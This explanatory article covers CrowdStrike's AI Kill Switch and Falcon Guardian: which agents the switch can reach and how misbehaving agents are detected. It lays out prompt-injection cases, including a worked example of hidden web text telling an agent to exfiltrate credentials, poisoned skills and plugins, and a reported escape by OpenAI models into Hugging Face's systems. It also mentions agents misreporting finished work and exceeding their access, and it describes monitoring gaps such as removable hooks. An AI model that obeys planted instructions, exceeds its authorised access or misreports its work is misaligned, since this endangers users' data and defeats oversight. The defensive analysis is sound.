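# How CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch stops AI agents

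## What CrowdStrike launched and why companies want to stop agents

The AI Kill Switch is a feature of Falcon Guardian, a CrowdStrike product that companies use to find, watch and control the AI agents running on their systems. CrowdStrike is an American security company that mainly sells software to detect and block intrusions on laptops and servers. It introduced the switch on 3 November 2026 at Fal.Con Europe, its conference in Barcelona. At launch, administrators could block an agent's access to its AI model only if the agent's requests passed through a gateway connected to Falcon Guardian. CrowdStrike also planned to let administrators end an agent's process on the device but gave no date, and wider containment across cloud systems, identities, business applications and browsers was still in development, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls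 Remain in Development* (2026).

The launch coverage can suggest that the switch does more than this. In its press release, which Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes at length, CrowdStrike wrote that a defender "can terminate it where it runs", keep it from launching again and cut off its network access. Elsewhere the release uses the future tense, saying the switch "will give" the person in charge that final control. CNBC's *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026) also begins with stopping agents, blocking relaunches and cutting off the network. Only later does it include CrowdStrike's explanation that the switch works through connected gateways and leaves the agent's code in place. The most exact wording is in the summary line of a CrowdStrike blog post (2026), which describes quick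 control over model access and a "foundation" for coordinated containment.

### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is software that repeatedly gets its next step from an AI model and carries it out with tools such as a command line, a browser or a business application. Suppose an employee tells an agent to collect last month's invoices and send a summary to a colleague. A program on the employee's laptop sends that request to the model, with a list of the tools it can use. The model returns text that is, in effect, an instruction to "search this folder for these words". The program runs the search, sends back the results and receives another instruction. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or something interrupts it.

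The model in this example doesn't access files directly. It usually runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though some companies run models on their own hardware. The program that keeps the loop going can run on an endpoint (a device such as a laptop, desktop or server), in a company's rented cloud environment, or on the servers of a software-as-a-service (SaaS) provider, whose applications customers use over the internet. Salesforce's Agentforce is a SaaS agent product.

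Tools are just as scattered. A command line is on the same machine as the program, while the invoice system may belong to another company on another continent. Many agents reach such systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. The agent also needs credentials, such as a password, a key, or a session the employee has already opened. CrowdStrike said in its March 2026 release that what agents do on a device is often indistinguishable from legitimate user activity. One reason is that agents often use the employee's own credentials.

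Every way of stopping an agent takes away one of these parts. Refusing its requests to the model leaves the program in place but without further instructions. Ending the program stops the loop, but the credentials may still work for anyone or anything that holds them next. Withdrawing the credentials or the network connection blocks access to the systems that depend on them, but the loop can keep running. None of these steps undoes an email that the agent has already sent.

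CrowdStrike can intervene through its Falcon sensor or through an AI gateway. The sensor is a program that customers install on their endpoints to record activity and enforce rules. An AI gateway is a server that requests to AI models pass through, so that a company can log, filter or refuse them. CrowdStrike sells its own, the Falcon AI Gateway, and includes it with Falcon Guardian at no separate charge. It also works with other firms' gateways, and in June 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) named Databricks, Google Cloud, Kong and Microsoft Azure among its partners. The sensor can detect what a program does on the machine, while a gateway can inspect only the traffic routed through it.

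### What "rogue" means

CrowdStrike and the press use the word "rogue" for three different situations. In all three, an agent does something its organisation did not authorise.

The simplest reason to stop an agent is that nobody approved it. For example, a developer might install a coding assistant and give it terminal access without telling anyone. Security people call this shadow AI. Even if the agent works well, the company does not know that it exists or what it can access. The company can prevent much of this by keeping a list of permitted agents and blocking all others from starting.

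A manipulated agent is harder to spot, because the company may have approved it months ago. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read (prompt injection), or tamper with an add-on that the agent uses. CrowdStrike's *AIDR* describes an early 2026 attack on ClawHub, a community registry of add-on "skills" for the agent OpenClaw. Agents that used the poisoned skill received code that silently sent data out. Stopping one of these agents would not fix the registry or the other agents that had used the same skill.

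Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. *Blast radius shrinks with CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian* (Villamil, 2026) reports a hypothetical example that AJ Shipley, CrowdStrike's chief product officer, gave in a broadcast interview. An employee in finance asks an assistant for a report, and the agent decides to request access to a developer's code repository, which the employee should never touch. CrowdStrike also reports that, in a real case, its threat hunters saw an agent try to complete a data-sharing task by sharing sensitive company material. When CrowdStrike announced its purchase of Fiddler AI, which makes tools for tracing what agents do, it added more ordinary failures, such as agents ignoring instructions or claiming to have done work they never completed.

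It is hard to say how common any of this is. CrowdStrike says that, on the endpoints it monitors, agents now trigger leads for its threat hunters at 2.5 times the rate humans do. But a lead is only a reason to investigate, and many may come from agents whose ordinary work resembles an intruder's. The figure also comes from a company that sells a product for stopping agents. Still, it suggests that a security team with many agents will fairly often have to decide whether to stop one, and that someone in the company will usually want to keep that agent.

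That last point explains much of the demand for a switch that stops a single agent. A company could always unplug the laptop or cancel its contract with the model provider, but that would stop many other things too. JetStream Security's *JetStream Releases 'AI Kill Switch' to Shut Down Individual Agents* presents the ability to stop one agent as the product's selling point. The reasons it lists for stopping an agent go beyond security and include faltering, overspending, and having to go offline for compliance reasons.

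### From watching prompts to stopping agents

CrowdStrike focused on chatbots before it turned to agents. Its first product in this line, Falcon AI Detection and Response, grew out of its acquisition of Pangea, and CrowdStrike (2025) made it generally available on 15 December 2025. That release mainly dealt with people typing into AI tools. NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian* describes it as focused on monitoring how staff used AI and blocking attacks in prompts, the text sent to a model.

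CrowdStrike made its next additions on 23 March 2026, at the RSAC security conference. It extended its prompt protection from the browser to desktop applications such as ChatGPT and Claude, began to look for shadow AI on endpoints, and gave security teams a live view of the scripts and commands that agents execute. Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Redefines Cybersecurity Architecture for Autonomous AI* (2026) notes that teams could use this view to isolate a compromised endpoint instantly. This already gave them a way to stop an agent, but it also cut off the machine and everything else running on it.

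Falcon Guardian followed on 1 September, at the company's main conference in Las Vegas. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) calls it the expanded successor to AI Detection and Response and identifies enforcement as the new element. The sensor now listed running and dormant agents on Windows and macOS machines and logged who had deployed each one. Administrators could name the agents they permitted, and Guardian blocked the rest. It also linked each agent's behaviour into a chain, from the user's prompt through the identity and tools involved to the effects on the system. Guardian used this chain to work out the blast radius, meaning the systems and data the agent had affected or could affect. The AI gateway was still in pre-beta, and CrowdStrike promised general availability in the following quarter.

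In a broadcast interview that same week, the hosts asked Shipley whether there was a kill switch for a rogue agent. Villamil reports that he said CrowdStrike did not have one, at least not in the form customers might expect, but that the idea was worth exploring. The qualification is fair, because Guardian could already keep an unapproved agent from running, and a team could isolate a whole machine. Customers probably had in mind a command that stops one particular agent, approved or not, while it is running.

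Other companies were already selling products called kill switches. JetStream, one of CrowdStrike's gateway partners, had released its switch over the summer, and *Straiker launches kill switch for enterprise AI agents* (Mitchell, 2026) reported Straiker's on 5 August. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* described a product from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account.

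CrowdStrike launched its kill switch two months after Shipley's answer. In September, the company had argued that agents should be controlled at the endpoint, because an agent's program runs there and a sensor there can see everything it does. The subtitle of the Guardian announcement included the phrase "the endpoint is the control point" (CrowdStrike, 2026). Yet the part of the kill switch that worked on 3 November operates at the gateway, which had become generally available by then. Customers were still waiting for the endpoint part, which best fits CrowdStrike's own argument. George Kurtz, the chief executive, nevertheless told customers that with a kill switch "you stay in control".

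### The Hugging Face incident and the Kill Switch Act

By then, people were already talking about AI "kill switches" for reasons that had little to do with office software. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had caused a security breach while it was testing their hacking abilities. The models had left the test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, and adds that Hugging Face had reported the breach a week earlier. OpenAI had prompted the models to pursue advanced exploitation inside the test, but nobody had authorised them to do so against another company.

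OpenAI has since rebuilt its emergency procedures. Axios reports that an AI monitor now reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In September, CrowdStrike's Shipley described a thousand or more agents "swarming to the problem" in the incident, and used it to argue for watching agents in real time and giving each its own identity. Only OpenAI could have used a kill switch in this case, because the agents belonged to it. Hugging Face could only defend its systems against them, as it would against any intruder.

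Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend.

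The bill has not become law and was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the newly elected Congress takes over in January. If that fails, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be better placed by then, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and will control the new House.

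Broadband Breakfast also notes that the bill as introduced might not cover the incident that prompted it, the Hugging Face breach. The bill counts only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to third parties. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

CrowdStrike's launch came a little over three months after the bill, and news reports often mention them together, but they give different parties the power to shut down AI. The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and it covers an operator that offers such a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. CrowdStrike's customers are organizations such as banks and hospitals that run agents for their own staff on rented models, and they would not meet the revenue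 test. A shutdown order under the bill would apply to the model itself and affect everyone who depends on it. When a bank uses CrowdStrike's switch on one of its agents, the provider's model keeps running for everyone else.

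## Which agents the switch can reach

CrowdStrike's product page advertises Falcon Guardian as a way to secure agents "everywhere they operate". That claim covers three abilities with very different reach. Guardian can detect an agent and list it in an inventory, and it can block an agent from running on company devices. Since 3 November, administrators can also stop an agent with the AI Kill Switch.

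A company sees its agents mostly through the Falcon sensor and connections to outside services. It needs the sensor to forbid agents and, for now, an AI gateway to stop them with the switch. It could therefore have a nearly complete list of its agents but be able to stop only a few.

### How Guardian finds agents

On a laptop, Guardian finds agents through records that the sensor already keeps. These records cover the commands, scripts, file activity and network connections of every application, whether or not it uses AI. A device without the sensor therefore adds nothing to Guardian's inventory. The inventory shows each agent's security status and includes dormant agents, so an administrator can find a forgotten coding assistant. NAND Research, an analyst firm that also does paid work for technology companies, notes that companies already running Falcon don't have to install anything new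 to get this inventory.

CrowdStrike also looks for the software around an agent. When it announced its discovery tools in March, CrowdStrike (2026) said they could find MCP servers, extensions to developers' code editors, and runtimes (programs that run a language model on the device). The tools link each item to what CrowdStrike knows about the machine, such as its privileges and how closely it connects to critical systems. An MCP server probably matters more on a payroll administrator's laptop than on a test laptop.

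CrowdStrike has been inconsistent about which operating systems the switch covers. On 1 September, it named Windows and macOS in a press release and added Linux in a blog post (CrowdStrike, 2026). In late November, the product page still listed Linux under "coming soon", and that page is probably the safer guide. Linux support matters because many companies run their own agents on Linux servers rather than laptops.

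The sensor can't look inside Microsoft's or Salesforce's servers, so CrowdStrike finds SaaS agents with a separate product, Falcon Shield. It connects to the provider's platform and reads the settings of the customer's agents, which show what tools and data they can use and who owns them. Falcon Shield puts these details into a common format, so a security team can compare an agent in Salesforce with one in Microsoft Copilot. In March, CrowdStrike listed connections to five services: Microsoft Copilot (Power Platform), Salesforce Agentforce, ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI Enterprise GPT and Nexos.ai.

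For other services, Shield falls back on DNS records, which log the lookups a device makes to turn a web address into a numerical one. If a laptop looks up the address of an AI service, a person or program on it has probably used that service. The lookup alone doesn't show whether it was an agent or a person typing into a chat window.

CrowdStrike's claims are least clear for agents that run in the cloud. In March it said its cloud security product could already find unknown AI use in a customer's cloud applications, including connections to outside models. It also planned to release a feature by the end of June that would inspect some of these applications' requests to models and let a security team isolate or terminate the workload. That feature would let the team stop certain cloud agents without the Kill Switch.

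Guardian's own inventory has been slower to cover the cloud. On the product page, CrowdStrike promises to find agents "across endpoint, SaaS, and cloud", but further down it lists discovery across cloud workloads, Kubernetes (a system for running applications on many servers) and managed AI platforms as still to come. Both statements may be true if CrowdStrike means that it can find applications that use AI but cannot yet list the agents among them.

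In the browser, CrowdStrike relies on an extension that inspects what employees send to AI tools, and on technology from Seraphic, a browser security company it acquired. In its March press release, CrowdStrike promised agent discovery in the browser too, but the features it then described protect browser activity, and none of them inventories browser agents.

### What the figure of 160 million counts

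In the same release, its earnings report for the last quarter of its 2026 financial year, CrowdStrike (2026) said its sensors detect more than 1,800 distinct AI applications and nearly 160 million "unique application instances" on customers' devices. CrowdStrike doesn't define an instance there, but it is presumably one copy of one application on one device.

These are counts of applications, and many AI applications are not agents. A desktop chatbot for rewording emails would presumably count the same as a coding agent with command-line access. The figures also don't separate approved software from shadow AI, or programs in daily use from ones nobody has opened for months.

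CrowdStrike says its software is on hundreds of millions of devices, so 160 million instances would average less than one per device. They are probably spread unevenly, with a dozen on some developers' machines and none on many office computers.

The count is of little use for working out which agents the Kill Switch can reach. It leaves out agents on SaaS providers' servers and on devices without a sensor, and it doesn't show how many applications send their requests through a gateway. CrowdStrike's own gateway was still in pre-beta six months later. The figures show that AI software had spread widely across company devices by early 2026, and that CrowdStrike was well placed to notice it.

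### The list of permitted agents

Guardian's list of permitted agents, called Agent Access Controls, applies only to managed endpoints, which are devices that the company administers and that have the Falcon sensor. Security teams have long used similar lists for ordinary software.

The September blog post describes what goes on the list more precisely than the press release does, as "supported AI agent types". An administrator therefore permits or blocks a type of agent, such as OpenAI's coding agent Codex, rather than each copy individually. CrowdStrike must support a type before an administrator can make a rule about it, and an agent that a developer wrote last week may not belong to any supported type. Neither announcement explains what happens to such an agent.

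A list like this works well against shadow AI. The company loses little by blocking an agent nobody has approved, and it doesn't have to catch the agent doing something wrong first.

The list offers much less protection against an approved agent that misbehaves. The finance assistant that asks for access to a code repository is on the list because the company wanted it there. The agent that picks up a poisoned add-on is also on the list, and its type stays the same when an attacker takes it over. Approval also tends to be broad. Developers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because it can work with files, command lines and the network. In a testimonial on CrowdStrike's product page, Jim Boyer, who directs cybersecurity and AI at the energy company Cogentrix, compares agents to teenagers because they have guidance but don't always stick to it.

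An administrator could respond by removing the misbehaving agent's type from the list. But that would presumably block every copy in the company, including colleagues' agents that were working normally. CrowdStrike also doesn't say whether the change would end a program that is already running or only prevent the next start. A kill switch ought to let the administrator stop just the misbehaving agent while it is running.

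### The gateway condition

The launch version of the switch works only on model requests that pass through a connected gateway, so somebody must set up each agent to send its requests there instead of straight to the model provider. For an agent that the company built itself, this may only require changing one address in a settings file. For a product that employees download, the switch works only if the maker allows this setup and someone has done it.

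It is also unclear how precisely the switch can target an agent. Alspach (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* that CrowdStrike's Shipley told reporters in a briefing before the Barcelona conference that a human could use it "with surgical precision" or shut down all AI. But the product page describes a less precise switch that cuts off "designated AI models and providers", and it also marks enforcement by agent type as "coming soon".

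Suppose a bank runs forty agents on the same provider's models, all through one gateway, and one of them starts copying customer records. If the administrator can designate only a model or a provider, the other thirty-nine stop as well. Enforcement by agent type would still stop every agent of that type. The bank might come closer to stopping only the one agent by giving each agent its own route through the gateway, if its gateway supports that. Shipley may have been describing what CrowdStrike intends to build, but customers should ask to see the switch stop a single agent before they rely on it to do so.

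### Five cases

The table applies this to five agents as of late November 2026. "Inferred" marks an answer that follows from how the product works but that CrowdStrike has not stated.

| Agent | Can Guardian see it? | Can the company forbid it with Agent Access Controls? | Can the Kill Switch stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent on a managed laptop, using a connected gateway | Yes, on Windows and macOS | Yes, if CrowdStrike supports its type | Yes, by blocking its model or provider. Inferred: other agents using the same model or provider through that gateway stop too |
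| The same agent, calling its model provider directly | Yes, on Windows and macOS | Yes, if CrowdStrike supports its type | Inferred: no |
| An agent running a model stored on a managed laptop | Yes for the runtime. Inferred: yes for the agent, if the sensor recognises it | Inferred: yes, if CrowdStrike supports its type | Inferred: no, unless its requests take a detour through a connected gateway |
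| An agent on a SaaS provider's servers | Yes, on the platforms that Falcon Shield connects to; elsewhere, only traces of use | Inferred: no, because the controls work on managed endpoints | Inferred: no, unless the provider sends the agent's model requests through the customer's gateway |
| An agent on an unmanaged device | Inferred: not on the device itself, though its requests may show up at a gateway | Inferred: no | Inferred: only if it uses a connected gateway |

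The two coding agents differ in a single setting. They may be the same program on the same laptop, and CrowdStrike promises a live inventory of supported Codex agents without requiring a gateway. But if the developer's copy calls OpenAI directly, the gateway never receives the request and can't refuse it. A company can close this gap by blocking direct traffic to model providers on its network, so that agents have to use the gateway to reach a model. That takes some planning, and it won't help much when the laptop is on a home network, unless the company also controls the laptop's traffic there.

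Guardian has other ways to interfere with a coding agent that bypasses the gateway. One is a hook, a point where the agent's program pauses for an outside check. CrowdStrike supports hooks in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenCode and Cursor. In Claude Code, a hook can check and block prompts and tool use as they happen, according to CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code*, and a customer sets it up by adding a few lines to the agent's settings file. Anyone who can edit that file can presumably remove the lines, so a company would want to lock it. Guardian can also inspect and filter AI traffic as it enters or leaves the device. CrowdStrike presents both as ways of enforcing policy, not as parts of the Kill Switch, but a customer with a misbehaving agent on a laptop might well use them first.

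An agent that runs on a local model is the hardest kind for a gateway control to stop, because its requests need never leave the machine. Such agents may become common. Kurtz told the Barcelona audience that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and frontier models were "literally everywhere". He was talking about attackers, but employees can download open-weight models too. To stop such an agent without cutting off the whole laptop, a company needs a control that acts on the device, such as the endpoint termination that CrowdStrike has promised.

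Customers usually don't control the server a SaaS agent runs on or the agent's route to the model. An administrator can often switch the agent off in the provider's settings, which is probably the quickest way in an emergency. Falcon Shield would help by showing which agents exist and who owns them. CrowdStrike says it is developing containment for SaaS applications, but it has not said which platforms will come first.

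A contractor might run an agent on an unmanaged personal laptop but get model access through the client's gateway. The client can't see what the agent does on the laptop or stop it from running, but it can cut the agent off from its model. If the contractor pays for a separate model subscription, the client can't do that either. It can still withdraw the contractor's access to company systems, which doesn't require a kill switch.

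The Kill Switch will probably miss most shadow AI, because a company is unlikely to have routed agents it doesn't know about through the gateway. The switch therefore works best on agents that the company has already approved and connected. For other agents, the list of permitted agents is more useful, at least on managed devices. Neither tool covers an approved agent that doesn't use the gateway. Apeksha Kaushik, a Gartner analyst quoted by Slashdot via CSO Online, likewise says that the switch's effectiveness will depend partly on which environments it covers.

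### The Claude Cowork integration

On the day it launched the Kill Switch, CrowdStrike announced an integration with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Neither company appears to have said that the switch can stop Cowork, although Subin reported the two announcements together.

The public record on the integration is mostly Kurtz's account of why it exists. He told CNBC that business customers had gone to Anthropic and said they couldn't deploy its AI without CrowdStrike, according to a Chinese-language summary of the interview, *CrowdStrike 宣称能立即阻止失控 AI 智能体* (杨, 2026). His account is evidence of demand, though he has an obvious interest in reporting it. It doesn't establish whether the integration lists Cowork agents, inspects what they do or can block them.

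In May, CrowdStrike (2026) connected Falcon to Claude's Compliance API, which lets customers retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. This brought activity from Claude Enterprise and the Claude Platform into CrowdStrike's system, and CrowdStrike promised "visibility and monitoring" in its headline. If the later Cowork integration works the same way, it will help a security team find out what an agent did, but the team will need something else to stop the agent.

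The late-November product page lists Claude Code but not Cowork among the agents that support hooks, though the list may only give examples, so it's unclear whether Cowork supports them. Until CrowdStrike or Anthropic publishes more, the cautious assumption is that, as with any other agent on a managed laptop, the sensor can probably detect Cowork, but the switch can stop it only if its model requests go through a connected gateway.

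## How a misbehaving agent is detected

Before an administrator can use the Kill Switch, someone has to notice that an agent is misbehaving. This is hard because an agent usually works under its user's account and permissions. If a developer's coding agent opens a file of passwords, the computer records that the developer's account opened it, just as it would if the developer had done so. In *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026), Andrew Obadiaru, a former auditor who now runs security at the testing firm Cobalt, says he can audit what a person does with the access he grants, but with an agent "there is just so much unknown in that process".

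A business application can usually identify only the account that sent a request, so it may not be able to tell an agent from the person whose account it is using. On the device itself, the operating system also records which program started each command, so the Falcon sensor can often trace a command to an agent. But this doesn't show whether the agent should have run the command, because coding agents routinely open configuration files, install packages and contact outside servers as part of their work.

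On 2 September, CrowdStrike also announced an identity provider for agents, a service that issues agents their own digital identities and checks them. In a keynote demonstration that Columbus describes, Guardian automatically registered an engineer's Claude agent with this service. If other systems accept these identities, their logs could record the agent as well as the employee. A security team would still need more evidence to tell whether the agent was doing what the employee wanted.

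### Three sources of evidence

CrowdStrike collects this evidence inside the agent's program, in the device's network traffic and in the operating system. When it launched the Kill Switch, CrowdStrike (2026) also announced that Guardian now brought the three together. An invented incident shows why it would want to:

1. A developer asks a coding agent to fix an error in a billing program. The agent searches the web for the error message and fetches a page that seems to explain it.
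2. The page contains a paragraph in white letters on a white background. It instructs AI agents to open the file that holds the developer's cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address, supposedly to verify the configuration.
3. The model treats the paragraph as part of its task and returns a command to open the file.
4. The agent's program runs the command and sends the result back to the model, as it would with any other tool.
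5. The model returns a second command, which would send the credentials to the outside address.

The hooks inside supported agents show most clearly what the agent was trying to do. A hook could record the developer's request, the visit to the web page and the call to open the file. An analyst could then see that the developer had asked only about a billing error. If the hook also captured the page's text, the analyst could find the instruction that led the agent to the credentials.

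A hook covers less of what happens after a tool starts. Columbus reports that in one of CrowdStrike's staged demonstrations, Claude Code installed a plugin from a public repository, and the plugin set up an MCP server on the same machine. That server then stole credentials every time the agent called a tool. Nobody had manipulated the model, so a product that monitored only prompts would not have flagged the plugin. A hook would presumably have recorded ordinary tool calls while a separate program stole the credentials. CrowdStrike doesn't get even this record from agents whose hooks it doesn't support.

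Network inspection could detect the agent's requests to its model and perhaps the attempt to contact the outside address. It could also reveal that the agent sends the file's contents to the model in step 4, which means the credentials leave the laptop even if the sensor blocks step 5. A model provider is a much less worrying recipient than a thief, but the company would probably want to replace the credentials anyway.

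Most AI services encrypt their traffic, so an inspection tool has to read it before encryption or decrypt it on the device. CrowdStrike doesn't explain on its product page how Guardian does this. Without the contents, an analyst would know only which service the agent contacted, when, and roughly how much data it sent. Traffic also doesn't reliably show what happens on the machine. An agent can delete a folder without opening a network connection. The command may have come from the model over the network, but the traffic alone wouldn't show whether it worked.

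The operating-system records fill much of that gap. They could show that the agent's program started a command line, which opened the credentials file, and that another command then tried to reach the outside address. The sensor can collect these records without the agent's cooperation, which matters if an attacker has tampered with the agent. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, argued at CrowdStrike's September conference that enforcement belongs "at the infrastructure layer, not in the agent's reasoning". Moses has a stake in Guardian, since Amazon was its first design partner, but his argument is sound because an agent that has accepted a false instruction is a bad judge of whether to follow it.

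The sensor can also act early on some of these records. CrowdStrike demonstrated it intercepting software packages from the public registries npm and PyPI during installation, before any script inside them could run. Coding agents install many such packages, often without a person looking at each one.

The operating system can't record why an agent took an action. The agent might have opened the same file with the same command if the developer had asked it to find out why the cloud login was failing. The records also cover only what happens on the device. When an agent uses a SaaS application to delete a customer's account, the sensor may record the connection but not the deletion, which happens on someone else's server.

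### Joining the evidence in the Agent Graph

CrowdStrike joins these records in what it calls the Agent Graph, which it says links an agent's activity with identities, tools, resources and the events that follow. A link might connect an agent to the employee whose account it uses, or a tool call to the file it opened.

For the invented incident, the graph would ideally connect the developer's request to the web page, the page to the command, and the command to the credentials file and the outside address. An analyst could then trace an alert about the outside address back to the web page, or a warning about the page forward to the file. Without the graph, the analyst would have to match three sets of records by hand, probably by comparing times and program names.

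CrowdStrike calls the result "a direct causal chain from prompt to runtime behavior and impact". The word "causal" is fair for some links, such as one program starting another, which the operating system records. But the link between the web page and the model's decision to open the file is an inference from the order of events and the wording of the page. The inference is easy in this case because the page asks for that very file. It would be much harder if the agent had read forty documents and then done something odd an hour later.

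The chain also depends on matching each tool call to the right process. CrowdStrike promises the chain for "supported agents" and does not explain in its September announcements how it does the matching. If a developer has four agents running at once under the same account, a wrong match could cause the wrong one to be blamed and stopped.

CrowdStrike hopes to learn more about why agents act by buying Fiddler AI, a purchase it expects to complete by the end of January 2027. It plans to use Fiddler's technology to build a product called Falcon Observe. According to Alspach, Kurtz compared the product to a flight recorder and promised that it would show both what an agent did and why. A model's explanation of its behaviour is not always correct, so an analyst would still want to check it against the other records.

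### Estimating the blast radius

Once an analyst has the chain, they work out how far the damage could spread. In the invented incident, the analyst would first follow the chain forward from the web page. The agent opened one credentials file, and its contents went to the model provider and possibly to the attacker. If those credentials give access to a store of customer invoices and a test server, both are in the blast radius even if nobody has touched them yet, because the attacker could reach them.

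The attacker would probably use the stolen credentials from another computer, where the company has no sensor, so the analyst has to check the cloud provider's logs to learn whether the attacker used them. CrowdStrike sends Guardian's data to Falcon Next-Gen SIEM (security information and event management), its system for collecting and searching security records. An analyst can use that system to compare Guardian's data with records from cloud services, identity systems and SaaS applications, provided the company collects them.

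The analyst would also search for other agents that had fetched the same page. Suppose there were five, of which three ignored the hidden paragraph, one opened its user's credentials file but sent nothing to the outside address, and one sent the file. The company would then have to replace three sets of credentials, including the original developer's, and investigate at least one confirmed theft.

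CrowdStrike demonstrated a search of this kind in September. Columbus reports that an engineer's Claude Code agent followed a link to a discussion on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A hidden instruction there told the agent to load a skill and send out the engineer's credentials for Amazon's cloud. The sensor blocked the attempt, and a query then found 12 agents that had used the same skill. These agents had been exposed to the attack, but no credentials left any machine in the demonstration.

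An estimate like this will be too low if some of the agents run where Guardian has no records, for example on unmanaged laptops. It can also be too broad to be useful. An agent with a system administrator's permissions could, in principle, affect almost everything the company owns. That is worth knowing before an incident, but it won't help an analyst decide what to check in the first ten minutes. The record of what the agent actually touched is a better place to start.

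### Attacks on agents and agents that go wrong unprompted

The invented incident is relatively easy to detect because it contains something hostile. Guardian uses SafeMind, a family of AI models that CrowdStrike built for security work, to look for prompt injection and other attacks on agents. A detector can learn what hidden instructions tend to look like, and a security team can search for a known malicious skill. Attackers can reword their instructions, but if the new wording gets past the detector, the sensor may still catch the agent when it tries to send credentials to an unfamiliar address.

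An agent that misbehaves on its own leaves no hostile text to detect. CrowdStrike's main example is a case that its threat hunters found. An agent was supposed to share internal project files with colleagues and, according to CrowdStrike's white paper, chose a public file-sharing service as the most efficient way. Nobody had compromised the agent. CrowdStrike writes in the white paper that the agent finished the task and exposed the data, but mentions only an attempt in a related blog post.

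Every step in that case could have looked ordinary. The agent was allowed to read the files, its user had asked it to share them, and people often use file-sharing services at work. Companies can't write a rule for every harmful action an agent might take. A rule against uploading internal files to public sites might have caught the upload, but only if somebody had thought to write it and the company could recognise the files as internal.

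CrowdStrike proposes to deal with such cases by learning what each agent normally does. On 4 November, the day after it launched the Kill Switch, CrowdStrike (2026) announced Agent Insider Threat Detection, which it says recognises abnormal behaviour "even when no rule is broken". In security, an insider threat usually means an employee who misuses legitimate access, but CrowdStrike applies the term to agents, which may have no bad intent. TECH+'s *AIエージェントは悪意がなくても内部脅威に、どう防ぐ？* (2026), an interview with the company's field technology chief Fabio Fratucello, makes this point in its headline. In a blog post about the announcement, CrowdStrike's Brandon Benke warns that a company's most dangerous agent may be one it has already approved.

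Shipley told reporters that CrowdStrike would record the normal behaviour, or baseline, of every agent and the person behind it, Alspach reports. The system would then raise an alert when an agent departed from its baseline. Including the person makes sense because, in Shipley's example of the finance assistant and the code repository, the request is strange for anyone in finance as well as for the assistant. A developer's agent could make the same request every day without being suspicious.

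Baselines have familiar weaknesses, and agents probably make some of them worse. A new agent has no history to compare with. An established agent may change its habits overnight because its maker has switched it to a new model or its user has moved to a new project, and either change could set off alerts about legitimate work. The system may also learn bad behaviour as normal if an agent has done it since its first day, such as uploading files to a public site every Friday.

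Customers could not yet rely on this feature in late November. CrowdStrike said in its announcement that it "will be available" in Falcon Next-Gen SIEM, and still listed behavioural baselines as "coming soon" on its product page several weeks later. Another feature from the same announcement, "coordinated multi-agent investigations", had become generally available. It lets CrowdStrike's own AI agents investigate an incident together. CrowdStrike says that these investigations cover threats such as prompt injection and data theft through AI assistants, and that the agents give a human analyst a verdict and proposed responses. This may save the analyst a good deal of time, but something must first trigger the investigation, and it is hard to get that first signal when an approved agent quietly does the wrong thing.

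### Human analysts and Falcon Complete

CrowdStrike sells two services in which people look for that signal. In Falcon Adversary OverWatch, threat hunters search customers' data for intrusions that automated detection has missed. On 1 September, CrowdStrike extended the cross-domain version of OverWatch to AI agents for customers who also buy Guardian. Falcon Complete for Falcon Guardian is a managed detection and response service, whose analysts watch a customer's agents around the clock, investigate alerts and respond to them.

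CrowdStrike says that the Falcon Complete analysts will assess an agent's intent and separate legitimate activity from malicious behaviour. They will have Guardian's chain of evidence and can learn from incidents at many companies, but they will often lack knowledge of the customer's business. For example, an outside analyst can see that an agent copied ten thousand invoices to a new server but may not know that the finance department is changing suppliers that week. Somebody at the company may have to explain this before the analyst can decide whether the agent is misbehaving.

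The service was not ready when CrowdStrike launched Guardian. On 1 September the company promised it for "later this quarter (Q3)", which meant by the end of September, or the end of October if CrowdStrike meant its financial year. A CrowdStrike page now advertises the service for AI applications, coding assistants and autonomous agents, and the late-November product page lists an introduction to managed detection for Guardian among the latest innovations. Customers can probably buy it now, but neither page gives a launch date, so a buyer should ask when coverage would start.

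### How accurate is the detection?

CrowdStrike has published little evidence of how well any of this works. The Guardian press release, the accompanying blog post and the late-November product page contain no detection rate, no false-alarm rate and no reference to an outside test of Guardian's detection. The September demonstrations show that the sensor can stop at least two realistic attacks, but CrowdStrike chose those attacks and knew they were coming.

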